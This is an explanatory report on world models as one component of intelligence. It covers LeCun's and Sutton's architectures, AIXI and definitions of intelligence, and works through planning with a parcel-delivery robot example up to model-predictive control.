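# World Models as One Component of Intelligence: How Planning, Goals, Memory and Control Use an Internal Model

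## What is a world model, and what are the other parts of a mind?

A world model predicts how an environment changes, usually given an agent's actions. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, such as a person, a rat, a warehouse robot or a chess program. The model takes a description of the present situation and a possible action, and returns a description of what would come next, or several possible descriptions with a probability for each. Control engineers use such models to steer machines, psychologists have long proposed that people and animals have them in their heads, and AI researchers now train them on video, game play and logs of robot movements.

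A mind needs more than predictions to make a decision. Someone who hears a forecast of rain must still think of taking an umbrella and decide whether they mind getting wet enough to carry one. A mind that uses a world model therefore needs other parts to propose actions, score outcomes, keep a record of what has happened so far, and determine when to stop thinking and act.

### The basic vocabulary

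Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a driver who slows down before an intersection in case a car on the other road ignores its stop sign. This simple example can illustrate all the basic terms.

The *state* is everything at one moment that affects what happens next: where the two cars are, how fast they are moving, how wet the road is, and whether the other driver has noticed the sign. The *observation* is the information about the state that reaches the agent. Our driver can see the other car but not whether its driver has noticed the sign. An *action* is what the agent does at that moment, such as braking or holding speed. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action.

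The parts described so far don't rank outcomes. A *reward function* does this by scoring states or outcomes, which defines what the agent is to achieve. It might give a large penalty for a collision and a small one for lost time. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the total future reward that a state will lead to. For example, approaching the junction too fast has a low value even before anything goes wrong.

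A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. "Slow down whenever a car approaches from the side" is a policy, and a driver can follow it without predicting anything. A *planner* is a procedure that compares possible actions by using a world model to predict their consequences. An agent is *model-based* when it chooses actions using a world model, and *model-free* when it chooses them from learned habits or values alone.

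Other fields have other names for much of this. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) collects some of them. Psychologists speak of an organism that receives stimuli and sends responses, and control engineers speak of a controller and a "plant". Engineers who minimise costs are doing the same thing as researchers who maximise rewards, with the sign reversed.

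The usual notation is that of the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can observe only in part. In the version that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out, two formulas describe the world at time *t*:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ ~ p( · | sₜ)

The sign "~" means "drawn at random from". The next state s depends on the present state and the action a; the observation o depends on the present state. "Markov" means that the present state is enough, so that knowing earlier states as well would not improve the prediction. (Zhu's full formulas also carry a label for the particular environment, one kitchen out of many.) The agent has only its history of observations and actions to go on, and its policy π turns that history and the task g into an action:

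hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ, g)

The agent's objective is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards r(sₜ, aₜ) over the whole episode. The value of a state under a policy is the same kind of sum, counted from that state onward:

V(s) = E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … | sₜ = s ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do.

The world model is the agent's own version of the world's transition function p. Zhu writes it p_θ, where θ stands for the numbers that the agent has learned. p_θ can differ from p, but a planner can use only p_θ. For each candidate series of actions, the planner runs p_θ forward from the present to produce a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted future states. It then adds up the rewards along each rollout and chooses the series with the highest total. The model does not always have to be learned. For example, the rules of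 chess give a chess program an exact one.

Histories grow longer with every step, so most agents compress them into a *latent state*, a learned internal description of the situation. The world model then predicts the next latent state instead of the next real one. Zhu notes that even an agent that can observe the full state may need its history, because past transitions show how this particular environment behaves. For example, a driver learns how slippery the road is from the last few times they braked.

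### Three meanings of the term

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition of a world model, and Zhu calls the term's meaning surprisingly ambiguous. Most of the confusion comes from three uses of the term.

In the oldest technical sense of the term, a world model predicts the consequences of actions. *Solaris* (2026), a paper about simulating Minecraft for several players at once, defines it as a model that takes an observation and a chosen action and predicts the resulting state. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses the term in much the same sense for robots, but notes that the literature also applies it to video predictors and to predictive structure inside large policies. This last kind is an *implicit world model*, which is knowledge of how the environment behaves that investigators can recover from a system even though nobody built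 a separate part to hold it.

People also use "world model" to mean an internal representation of the current situation. A driver who remembers that a cyclist is hidden behind a parked van has a world model in this sense, even if it includes no actions or predictions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) distinguishes the *state*, an internal representation of the current environment, from the *dynamics*, which describe how that state changes over time. The two are easy to confuse because predictions start from the current state, so an error in the state can make a prediction wrong even when the dynamics are accurate.

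The newest use of the term covers systems that generate video or whole explorable scenes. Only some of these systems respond to a user's actions. *Solaris* describes a growing trend of using video-generation models as "world simulators". The survey *World Models* objects to how loosely the label is now used, because a video generator may qualify by producing realistic footage without modeling actions, while a small model that supports good planning can seem too modest to qualify. The survey favors distinguishing *predictive world models*, which forecast states conditional on actions and support decisions, from *generative world simulators*, which produce realistic sensory data and need not allow any control.

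These are roles, and a single system can fill more than one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) discusses computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's distinction between renderers, simulators and planners, then describes one system that does all three jobs in different modes. In one mode it generates video and sound, in another it predicts the effects of actions, and in a third it proposes actions together with their expected visual results.

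In this report, *world model* means a model that predicts the consequences of actions. It may work on pixels, latent states, or explicit objects and geometry. A video simulator counts if it takes an action as input and returns what follows from it. We call the internal picture of the present the state or latent state. This narrow sense of *world model* is useful because it is the only one of the three that lets a planner predict the results of hypothetical actions. It also excludes action selection, goals and memory, so we can examine them separately.

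### From tide predictors to neural networks

The idea of a world model is older than the term. *What are mental models?*, a short history, traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of the facts and carries out mental experiments on it. The version that AI researchers cite most comes from *The Nature of Explanation*, by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943). Craik divided thought into three steps: translating an outside process into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the results back into outside events. His favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It combines oscillations of several frequencies, and the result rises and falls as the water does at a given harbour.

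Craik's point was that trying things out in a model saves work. An engineer can test a bridge in thought instead of building one after another and sending a train over each. Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, conclude which is best and react to situations before they arise. Doing this takes more than a model. Kelvin's machine predicts the tide but doesn't decide when a ship should sail. The organism also needs something to supply the alternatives and a standard for judging which is best.

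In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* paired a control network, which acted, with a model network, which learned to predict the controller's next inputs. Some of those inputs were special "pain" and "pleasure" units, which the controller had to learn to keep at fixed desired levels. To improve an action, the system needed a gradient, the slope that shows which small change in the action would lower the pain. The outside world does not supply this gradient, but the system could compute it by tracing predicted pain back through the model network to the action responsible.

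Schmidhuber also described how the controller and model could get stuck. If the controller settles into repeating one action, the model can't learn what the alternatives would do, so perfect predictions for the actions taken don't guarantee good behaviour. His students got the best results in a task of balancing a pole on a cart when they replaced the learned model with the exact equations. Attempts at first failed after about 25 steps, but within a few hundred trials some lasted over 1,000.

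The term "world model" was in use by 1990, when *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) used it for a learned model inside a planner. One network proposed a plan, and the system improved the plan by passing gradients through a chain of copies of the world model.

Current interest in world models owes much to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats as an explicit revival of the 1990 design. Their agent learned to drive a simulated racing car from video. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, z. A second network with a running memory, h, predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and that memory, written as P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ). A controller turned z and h into steering, acceleration and braking. Ha and Schmidhuber called the first two networks together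 the world model. These networks had about 4.8 million adjustable numbers and learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving, without receiving the reward. Only the controller, which had 867 adjustable numbers, learned from the reward.

When the controller received only the compressed frame, it averaged 632 points over 100 tracks, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. When it also received the predictor's memory, h, it averaged 906, above the 900 required to solve the task. The agent did no planning while it drove. The controller used h, which holds information about what is likely to come next, but never simulated possible futures. Some of the gain may come from memory rather than prediction, since a single frame doesn't show speed and h retains information from earlier frames. In another experiment, using the shooting game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely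 inside the model's predictions, and it worked in the real game without further training.

### LeCun's six modules

The best-known recent plan of a whole mind built around a world model comes from Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes six modules:

- The *configurator* is the executive. It adjusts the other modules to suit the task.
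- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from the senses.
- The *world model* fills in what perception misses about the present and predicts plausible future states.
- The *cost* module gives each state a single number for discomfort. Part of it is hard-wired and never learns (pain, hunger, curiosity), and part is a trainable *critic* that predicts future discomfort, much as a value function predicts future reward.
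- *Short-term memory* holds past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen one to the muscles or motors.

In the driver example, the configurator first prepares the modules for the junction, so that perception picks out cars and signs and ignores the leaves on the roadside trees. A deliberate decision then goes through seven steps in LeCun's proposal.

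1. Perception estimates the present state: two cars, their speeds, the distance to the crossing. The cost module scores it, and so far all is well.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions, perhaps to hold speed for the next five seconds.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow. It may return more than one future, including one in which the other car fails to stop.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds the scores up. The future with the collision makes the total high.
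5. The actor changes the series to bring the total down, for example by braking a little earlier. Every module is differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the cost, so the actor need not guess. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat several times.
6. The actor carries out the first action of the best series, or the first few, and the cycle begins again with fresh observations.
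7. Memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

The world model performs one of the procedure's seven steps. LeCun says the procedure is essentially *model-predictive control*, except that his system would learn the model and the cost function. Control engineers have used that method's forward models since the 1950s.

LeCun calls this deliberate route Mode-2. In Mode-1, the state goes straight to a policy inside the actor, which returns an action without using the world model or the cost. He compares Mode-2 with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 2, which is slow, deliberate thought, and Mode-1 with System 1, which is fast intuition. Mode-2 can also train Mode-1 by adjusting the policy until its output matches the actions that planning produced. Similarly, a driver who at first has to think hard at junctions eventually brakes out of habit. Acting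 by habit leaves the world model free for other tasks, which matters because LeCun's design has only one world-model engine, and it can handle only one demanding task at a time.

All of this is an unfinished proposal. Meta AI listed details that still had to be worked out, including how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the short-term memory.

### Sutton's four components

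Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wanted to find common ground among psychology, neuroscience, economics, control theory and AI, so he included only parts of a mind that many of these fields already recognise. The four parts are perception, a reactive policy, a value function and a transition model. They share a signal called the *subjective state*, which summarises everything the agent has observed and done so far. Perception updates this summary at each step from the previous summary, the latest observation and the latest action, without going back over the full history.

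At Sutton's junction, perception registers the other car and updates the subjective state. The reactive policy immediately turns that state into an action, and the driver eases off the accelerator. Perception and the policy both have to be fast because together they set the agent's reaction time. Meanwhile, the transition model uses the same subjective state to predict the next states under braking and under holding speed, and the value function scores those predictions. If braking leads to a better state, the policy shifts towards braking. Planning in this scheme changes the policy, which then chooses the action. LeCun's planner searches for the next action itself, and the policy later learns to produce the actions the planner found.

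Sutton and LeCun put the goal in different places. Sutton treats reward as a signal from outside the agent's direct control, so he formally places its source in the world. LeCun puts the hard-wired cost inside the agent and insists that learning must never alter it, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Sutton's architecture also has no configurator, so no part of it directs what the other parts attend to.

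Sutton and LeCun also use the word "model" differently. Sutton considered calling his fourth component a world model but decided against it because much of an agent's model of the world is already in perception and its representations. For example, a chess player who sees threats and weak pawns in a position has done much of the modelling before predicting any moves. LeCun's world model does part of that work, since it also fills in missing facts about the present. Removing "the world model" would therefore take a different amount out of each design.

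They agree that predicting, scoring and acting are separate jobs, which is the division that matters most for the rest of this report. This is how researchers divide the problem, and brains may divide it differently. Sutton says that few agents have all four components fully developed, and that his framework does not cover exploration or curiosity.

### A robot with a parcel

A small example will serve to put the parts together one at a time. A robot has to carry a parcel to an office, and two corridors lead there. The short one usually gets it through, the long one nearly always does, and failure on either leaves the robot at a locked gate, where it can ask once for a key. The robot always knows which place it is in, so its observation and its state are the same. Its world model is this table:

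| Where the robot is | Action | Cost | Chance of reaching the office | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the short corridor | 1 | 0.7 | Locked gate (0.3) |
| Start | Take the long corridor | 4 | 0.95 | Locked gate (0.05) |
| Locked gate | Ask for a key | 2 | 0.5 | Parcel undelivered (0.5) |

In the notation above, the first row is p(office | start, short corridor) = 0.7. The table also gives the units of battery that the model predicts each step will use. In one possible rollout, the robot goes from the start down the short corridor to the locked gate, then gets a key and goes through to the office. If the robot takes the short corridor and is willing to ask for the key, this rollout has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and uses 3 units. The table doesn't show what a delivered parcel is worth or how much a unit of battery matters, so it gives the robot no reason to take either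 corridor or even to leave the start.

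## Why is a good world model not the same as general intelligence?

The robot's table is small, but even a bigger and better model might not be enough for it to decide what to do. Chess illustrates this because every player already has a perfect model of the game. The rules fit on a page and fix exactly which position follows from each move, with no chance or hidden information. A beginner who has learned them has as accurate a model as a grandmaster does, but still loses to the grandmaster.

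### What the rules of chess leave out

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but not which are good. In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated that one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, so a 40-move game can go in roughly 10¹²⁰ ways. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a player with infinite computing power could solve chess by working through all of them. Any other player has to stop after a few moves and judge unfinished positions. For this, Shannon suggested a crude value function, using numbers that don't appear in the rules. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as mobility.

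The rules don't predict which reply the opponent will choose either, only what each possible reply would lead to. Chess programs usually assume the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, which is sensible against a strong player but too cautious against a weak one.

The rules of chess also define checkmate, but a player can know them without wanting to win. A parent trying to win and a parent letting a child win use the same rules and search the same possible games for opposite results.

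### AIXI: the parts in one equation

Chess is an unusually tidy world. AIXI, an idealised agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, can help show whether the same division holds in any world. It has unlimited computing power and begins with no knowledge of its surroundings. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from two existing theories. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities of what may happen, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction specifies how it should predict when it doesn't know them.

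AIXI lives for *m* cycles. In each one it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in cycle *k* as a single line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The line is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum is the predictor. Each q is a program that might be the world. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. It feeds the agent's actions to q and returns the observations and rewards that q produces. The sum includes only programs whose output matches all of AIXI's experience so far, followed by the particular future under consideration. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) is larger for shorter programs. A 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit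 one. AIXI learns by dropping programs whose output conflicts with its experience.

The goal, in square brackets, is the total reward from now until the last cycle. For chess, Hutter suggests a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

The alternating "max" and Σ signs are the planner. Each Σ averages over what might happen next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. "Arg max" means AIXI takes the first action of the best plan.

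Each part of AIXI can change while the others stay the same. Replacing the sum over programs with the rules of chess and a fixed opponent turns AIXI into a chess player that searches every game to the end. Reversing the sign of the rewards makes it play to lose, but doesn't change its model of how the pieces move. Removing the max signs and the rewards leaves Solomonoff's predictor, which can forecast the consequences of any move but doesn't choose moves.

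AIXI has no habits or learned value function because it can always search to the end of its life. It also has no separate curiosity drive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later.

### Which part is impossible, and which is only expensive

No computer can run AIXI because of its predictor. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can tell which ones. Leike and Hutter showed that if the agent already knows its environment, and a computer can simulate that environment, then a program can find an action whose value is within any chosen margin ε of the best. They also showed that no program can do this when the universal predictor replaces the known environment.

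At best, a program can give answers that eventually settle on the right one, without ever signalling that they have settled. Mathematicians call this *limit-computable*. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit-computable by default, and becomes so only if the agent accepts an error of ε and its value function is defined differently.

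Perfect prediction would therefore make good actions computable, but finding them would still take a lot of computation. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, the world has two possible responses, and the agent looks 20 steps ahead. The planner faces 4²⁰ branches, about 1.1 trillion. A perfect model predicts each branch correctly but doesn't reduce their number. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that, when an agent can observe only part of its world, deciding whether any policy can beat a given score is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. The result holds even when the agent's actions don't change the hidden state.

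To build a working approximation of AIXI, researchers had to reduce the computation it needs. They replaced the universal predictor with a method from data compression, and the exhaustive search with one that samples promising branches. According to Hutter, the program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### Where a world model enters a definition of intelligence

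AIXI also gave rise to a formal measure of intelligence. Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the description into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, and V_μ(π) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments get more weight.

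Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence has no term for a world model, so a model can raise an agent's score only by helping it collect reward. Two agents with identical models get different scores if one plans better, and a policy that did well without a model would not score lower for lacking one. A chess engine that can only play chess scores almost nothing, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

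The weights in Legg and Hutter's average are the most disputed part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify giving simple environments more weight. Genewein and colleagues mention a related criticism, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in ours. The weights matter for world models because they determine which knowledge raises the score. Detailed knowledge of kitchens or proteins could be very useful on Earth but add very little to Legg and Hutter's average.

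François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For him, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can increase it through programming or more data.

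On Chollet's definition, a world model can count for or against a system, depending on how much experience and built-in knowledge the system needed to acquire it. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a million games and the other after a thousand. The second is more intelligent by this definition, although both may end with equally good models. If the developers had written the rules into the program, Chollet would discount the model because the program didn't learn it.

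AIXI's predictor does very well by that standard. Genewein and colleagues note that no other method makes a smaller total prediction error, averaged over all computable environments. This predictor comes closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than an accurate finished model does, but it covers only part of his definition because the system must still turn its predictions into skilled action.

### LeCun: the model is what's missing

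None of the participants in the current debate thinks a predictor alone is a complete mind, but they disagree about which part today's systems lack. Most of these systems are built on *language models*, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text.

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He accepts that language models are useful and will get better at writing code, but according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he maintains that this is "not going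 to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

The best argument for his view is that engineers already have most of the other parts. They know how to search and how to optimise a series of actions for a stated objective, but they can't write down how a pile of laundry will move when a hand pulls on it. Chess supports this reading. Its rules provide an exact model of the game, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997, when no robot could tidy a bedroom. Leike and Hutter similarly argue that infinite computing power would make chess trivial, while driving a car or babysitting a nephew would still seem hard. In AIXI too, the predictor is the part that no computer can run.

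Chess also suggests that a good world model leaves much of the work undone. Programmers had an exact model of the game from the start, but nearly half a century passed between Shannon's proposal for a chess program and Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. They spent those years on search, evaluation and faster hardware. A perfect model of laundry might leave a similar amount of work.

AMI's aims fit the modest claim that a world model is one component of intelligence. The company wants systems that understand the world, but its statement also lists persistent memory, reasoning, planning and control. LeCun's 2022 design likewise had five modules besides the world model. He thinks a world model is the main thing language models lack, which is compatible with the chess and AIXI examples, where other parts are needed too.

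It is less clear whether the gap is as wide as LeCun thinks. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI systems that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These are impressive, but mathematics and code, like chess, have rules that are written down exactly and results that a computer can check. LeCun's claim is mainly about situations where nobody has written down the rules. Evidence from robots would test it better, but Zhu can point only to early studies that use general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude for robot control.

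### Broad prediction: one distribution for policy and model

A second group expects prediction on a large enough scale to supply the world model and the policy together. Zhu sets out the mathematics behind this hope. Take everything that an agent has observed and done (h), and its task (g). A predictor could learn the joint probability of its next action and the observation that follows. By the ordinary rules of probability, this splits in two ways:

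p(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ, g) = π(aₜ | hₜ, g) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

p(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ, g) = p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, g) × p(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ₊₁, g)

In the first line, a policy picks an action and a world model predicts the result. In the second, the system first forecasts what will happen, then uses an *inverse dynamics model* to infer which action would lead there.

Suppose 1,000 drivers are recorded approaching the junction from the last section. Of these, 800 brake and none of them crash, while 200 hold their speed and 10 of them crash. These counts contain a policy (brake with probability 0.8) and a world model (holding speed leads to a crash with probability 10/200, or 0.05). They can also be split starting from the outcome, in which case 1 per cent of drivers crash, and everyone who crashes had held their speed. A language model trained on long records of alternating observations and actions has to predict both,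 so the same training teaches it to act and to predict what happens next.

Training a system both to predict images and to choose actions can help even if it never uses its forecasts. A robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while a camera image has hundreds of thousands, so predicting images gives the system far more to learn from in each example. Zhu describes a system, Fast-WAM, that trained on both tasks and then acted without predicting any future images. It was competitive with systems that did predict them.

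The recordings show what drivers did, which is not the best policy. A system that copies the drivers will hold its speed one time in five. It could instead predict the action that goes with a good result, much as a system called Decision Transformer predicts actions for a desired total reward, but this hardly helps here. Of the 990 drivers who didn't crash, 800 braked, so the system would brake 81 per cent of the time. Given the same figures, a planner designed to avoid crashes would brake every time. The joint distribution contains the information needed to make the right choice, but making it also requires a way to compare the options and rank their results.

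The recordings can also mislead. Many of the drivers who held their speed may have seen the other driver wave them through. The risk is higher than 5 per cent for a driver who gets no such wave, and more footage of the same kind won't show this unless the wave is visible. Genewein and colleagues note that watching others can therefore be insufficient for learning to make decisions. Zhu adds that predicting plausible sequences doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods.

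A chess program trained only to predict amateur games would have the same problem. It would learn the rules and how amateurs tend to play, but to beat them it would also have to compare possible moves to find better ones, or copy the moves of someone who had already done so.

AIXI gives defenders of broad prediction a stronger argument, because mathematicians have shown that its predictor could, in principle, do most of the work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a variant called Self-AIXI as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a model of the environment and a model of the agent's own behaviour. The agent predicts how it will act later and picks the action that looks best now, given that forecast.

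This can go wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a case in which the agent can play "up" or "down" and the reward depends on its whole series of actions. The agent starts out convinced that, whatever it does now, it will soon return to playing "up" forever, which earns nothing. It therefore never plays "down", so it never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. Someone who is sure they will give up the piano within a week has the same reason not to start. An agent that planned over the whole future would have found the better policy.

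Genewein and colleagues regard large-scale training on text as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor. They think it may achieve a lot, but they say that following AIXI's design would mean adding explicit planning. Many current models are also further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success at tasks. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether this teaches models to make decisions internally, without a separate planner.

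### Sutton: goals and experience first

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also argued that next-token prediction doesn't count as a real goal, because it doesn't aim to change anything in the world. In his view, an agent needs a goal to tell better actions from worse ones, and it needs to act for itself to find out whether its predictions were right.

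The junction example supports him on the second point. A driver who brakes only some of the time, for reasons unrelated to other drivers' waves, learns what each choice does. AIXI also learns what each of its choices does. Its equation includes a reward from the start, and its predictor learns only from the agent's own history.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides stronger support. Its agent, AIQI, has no explicit world model, unlike all earlier agents with comparable proofs of optimality in general environments, such as AIXI. AIQI predicts the total future reward that would follow each possible action, giving later rewards less weight. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random. It learns to make these predictions from its past actions and the rewards that followed them. Kim and Lee prove that its performance eventually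 comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided that the true relation between its actions and its rewards is among the hypotheses it considers.

An earlier proof shows that no agent that always acts deterministically can meet this standard for small margins. That rules out AIXI, so even the best possible predictor isn't enough for an agent that fails to explore.

The theorem sets no time limit, however, and early mistakes don't count against the agent. Learning by trial and error is harder for robots. Zhu points out that trials are slow, they can break things or hurt people, and the world doesn't reset afterwards. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and concludes that without a teacher early in its life, it would run out of battery. The chess program AlphaZero could learn its evaluation by playing against itself because chess allows millions of harmless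 games, but its search still relied on rules its programmers had supplied.

Sutton is right that no predictor supplies its own goal, and the example of AIXI with reversed rewards shows why. But a system can still learn to predict before it is given goals and experience of acting on them. A robot that can already roughly predict what happens to dropped plates can break fewer of them while pursuing its goal. Sutton's complaint also applies best to language models that have been trained on text but not yet with reinforcement learning, because they haven't yet been rewarded for the results of their actions.

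### Does understanding go beyond the model?

LeCun, Sutton and the defenders of broad prediction all treat a world model as a way of understanding the world. *Beyond World Models*, by Gupta and Pruthi (2025), questions this. They take a world model to be an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim that having such a representation isn't enough for human-like understanding, though they don't claim that AI can't understand anything.

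The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a huge network of spring-loaded dominoes that works as a computer and tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, the operator places 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips the first one. A certain domino, which falls only if the machine finds a divisor, stays standing. A model that tracks every domino can provide the explanation that none of its neighbours fell, because none of their neighbours fell, and so on back to the start, but the explanation a person wants is that 641 is prime.

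Gupta and Pruthi argue that defending the theory by counting "641 is prime" as one of a world model's states would make it irrefutable. If any concept can be a state, adding another state can explain away any failure of understanding, and the explanation then comes from the states rather than the model.

That reply overlooks a difference that an experimenter can test in the case of the dominoes. A model that includes "prime" as a state can predict the result for the next number without following thousands of dominoes. It will also predict correctly for a second machine with a different layout, where a model that only tracks dominoes must start again. AIXI's predictor would also favour the concept, because "the domino falls if the number has a divisor" is a very short program. A state that shortens the model and improves its predictions in new cases is no more ad hoc than the concept of temperature.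 *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly treats prediction as a way to test and refine understanding, which matters more than the forecasts.

Gupta and Pruthi's other examples are harder to answer. One is mathematical proof, where a reader can check that each step follows from the last and still have no idea why the author took those steps. They quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said such a proof seems arbitrary until the reader sees in it "an intelligence constantly conscious of the end to be attained". Another is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

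In both cases the missing knowledge is about purposes, meaning what problem someone faced and how a step helped to solve it. Goals and plans contain that knowledge, but a transition function doesn't, however rich its states, unless it also models the person who was trying to solve the problem. You can use the rules of chess to check that every move in a game was legal, but to understand why White gave up a rook on move 20, you have to work out what White was planning.

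## How does planning turn predictions into actions?

The parcel robot has a table of probabilities and battery use, but the table gives no value to delivering a parcel. Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 15 and each unit of battery used subtracts 1. The robot can now compare the two corridors, and its choice depends on how far ahead it plans.

### Looking one step further

A robot that looks one step ahead considers only the corridor it is about to enter. It may end up at the locked gate, so it needs some value for being there, and the simplest choice is 0, as if the trip ended at the gate. The corridors then score:

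short: 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 9.5

long: 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 0 − 4 = 10.25

The robot takes the long corridor. If it looks one step further, it finds that it can ask for a key at the gate. This costs 2 and works half the time, so the gate is worth 0.5 × 15 − 2 = 5.5. The scores become:

short: 9.5 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 11.15

long: 10.25 + 0.05 × 5.5 = 10.525

Now the short corridor is better, although the world model and the goal haven't changed. The extra step showed that the gate isn't so bad, and the short corridor leads there six times as often as the long one.

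A robot that already had 5.5 stored as the gate's value would choose the short corridor after looking only one step ahead. A value function lets a search stop early because it stands in for what the search would have found further on. The value doesn't have to be exact, because the robot will choose the short corridor whenever its estimate for the gate is above 3. It would make the same choice with an estimate of 4 or 9, but would go the long way round with an estimate of 2.

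The robot can calculate the 5.5 just before it sets off, or calculate it beforehand and store the result. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) calls the first approach *decision-time planning* and the second *background planning*. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to choose its next action. In background planning, it uses the model to improve a policy, which it can then follow without simulating anything.

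### Model-predictive control

The parcel robot has only two corridors to compare. A robot arm can move any distance in any direction, so its planner can't list all the options. The usual solution is model-predictive control, which LeCun adopted for the deliberate mode of his design. In a version for a robot with a camera, the loop runs like this:

1. Turn the current camera image into a latent state, and do the same with an image of the goal.
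2. Draw many random sequences of actions, all of the same length. This length is the planning *horizon*.
3. Run the world model along each sequence, and score the rollout by how close its last state comes to the goal.
4. Draw new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeat step 3. Do this several times.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, discard the rest and start again with a new image.

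Discarding most of the plan limits the effect of wrong predictions. If the gripper stops a centimetre to the left of where the model predicted, the next plan starts from the gripper's actual position.

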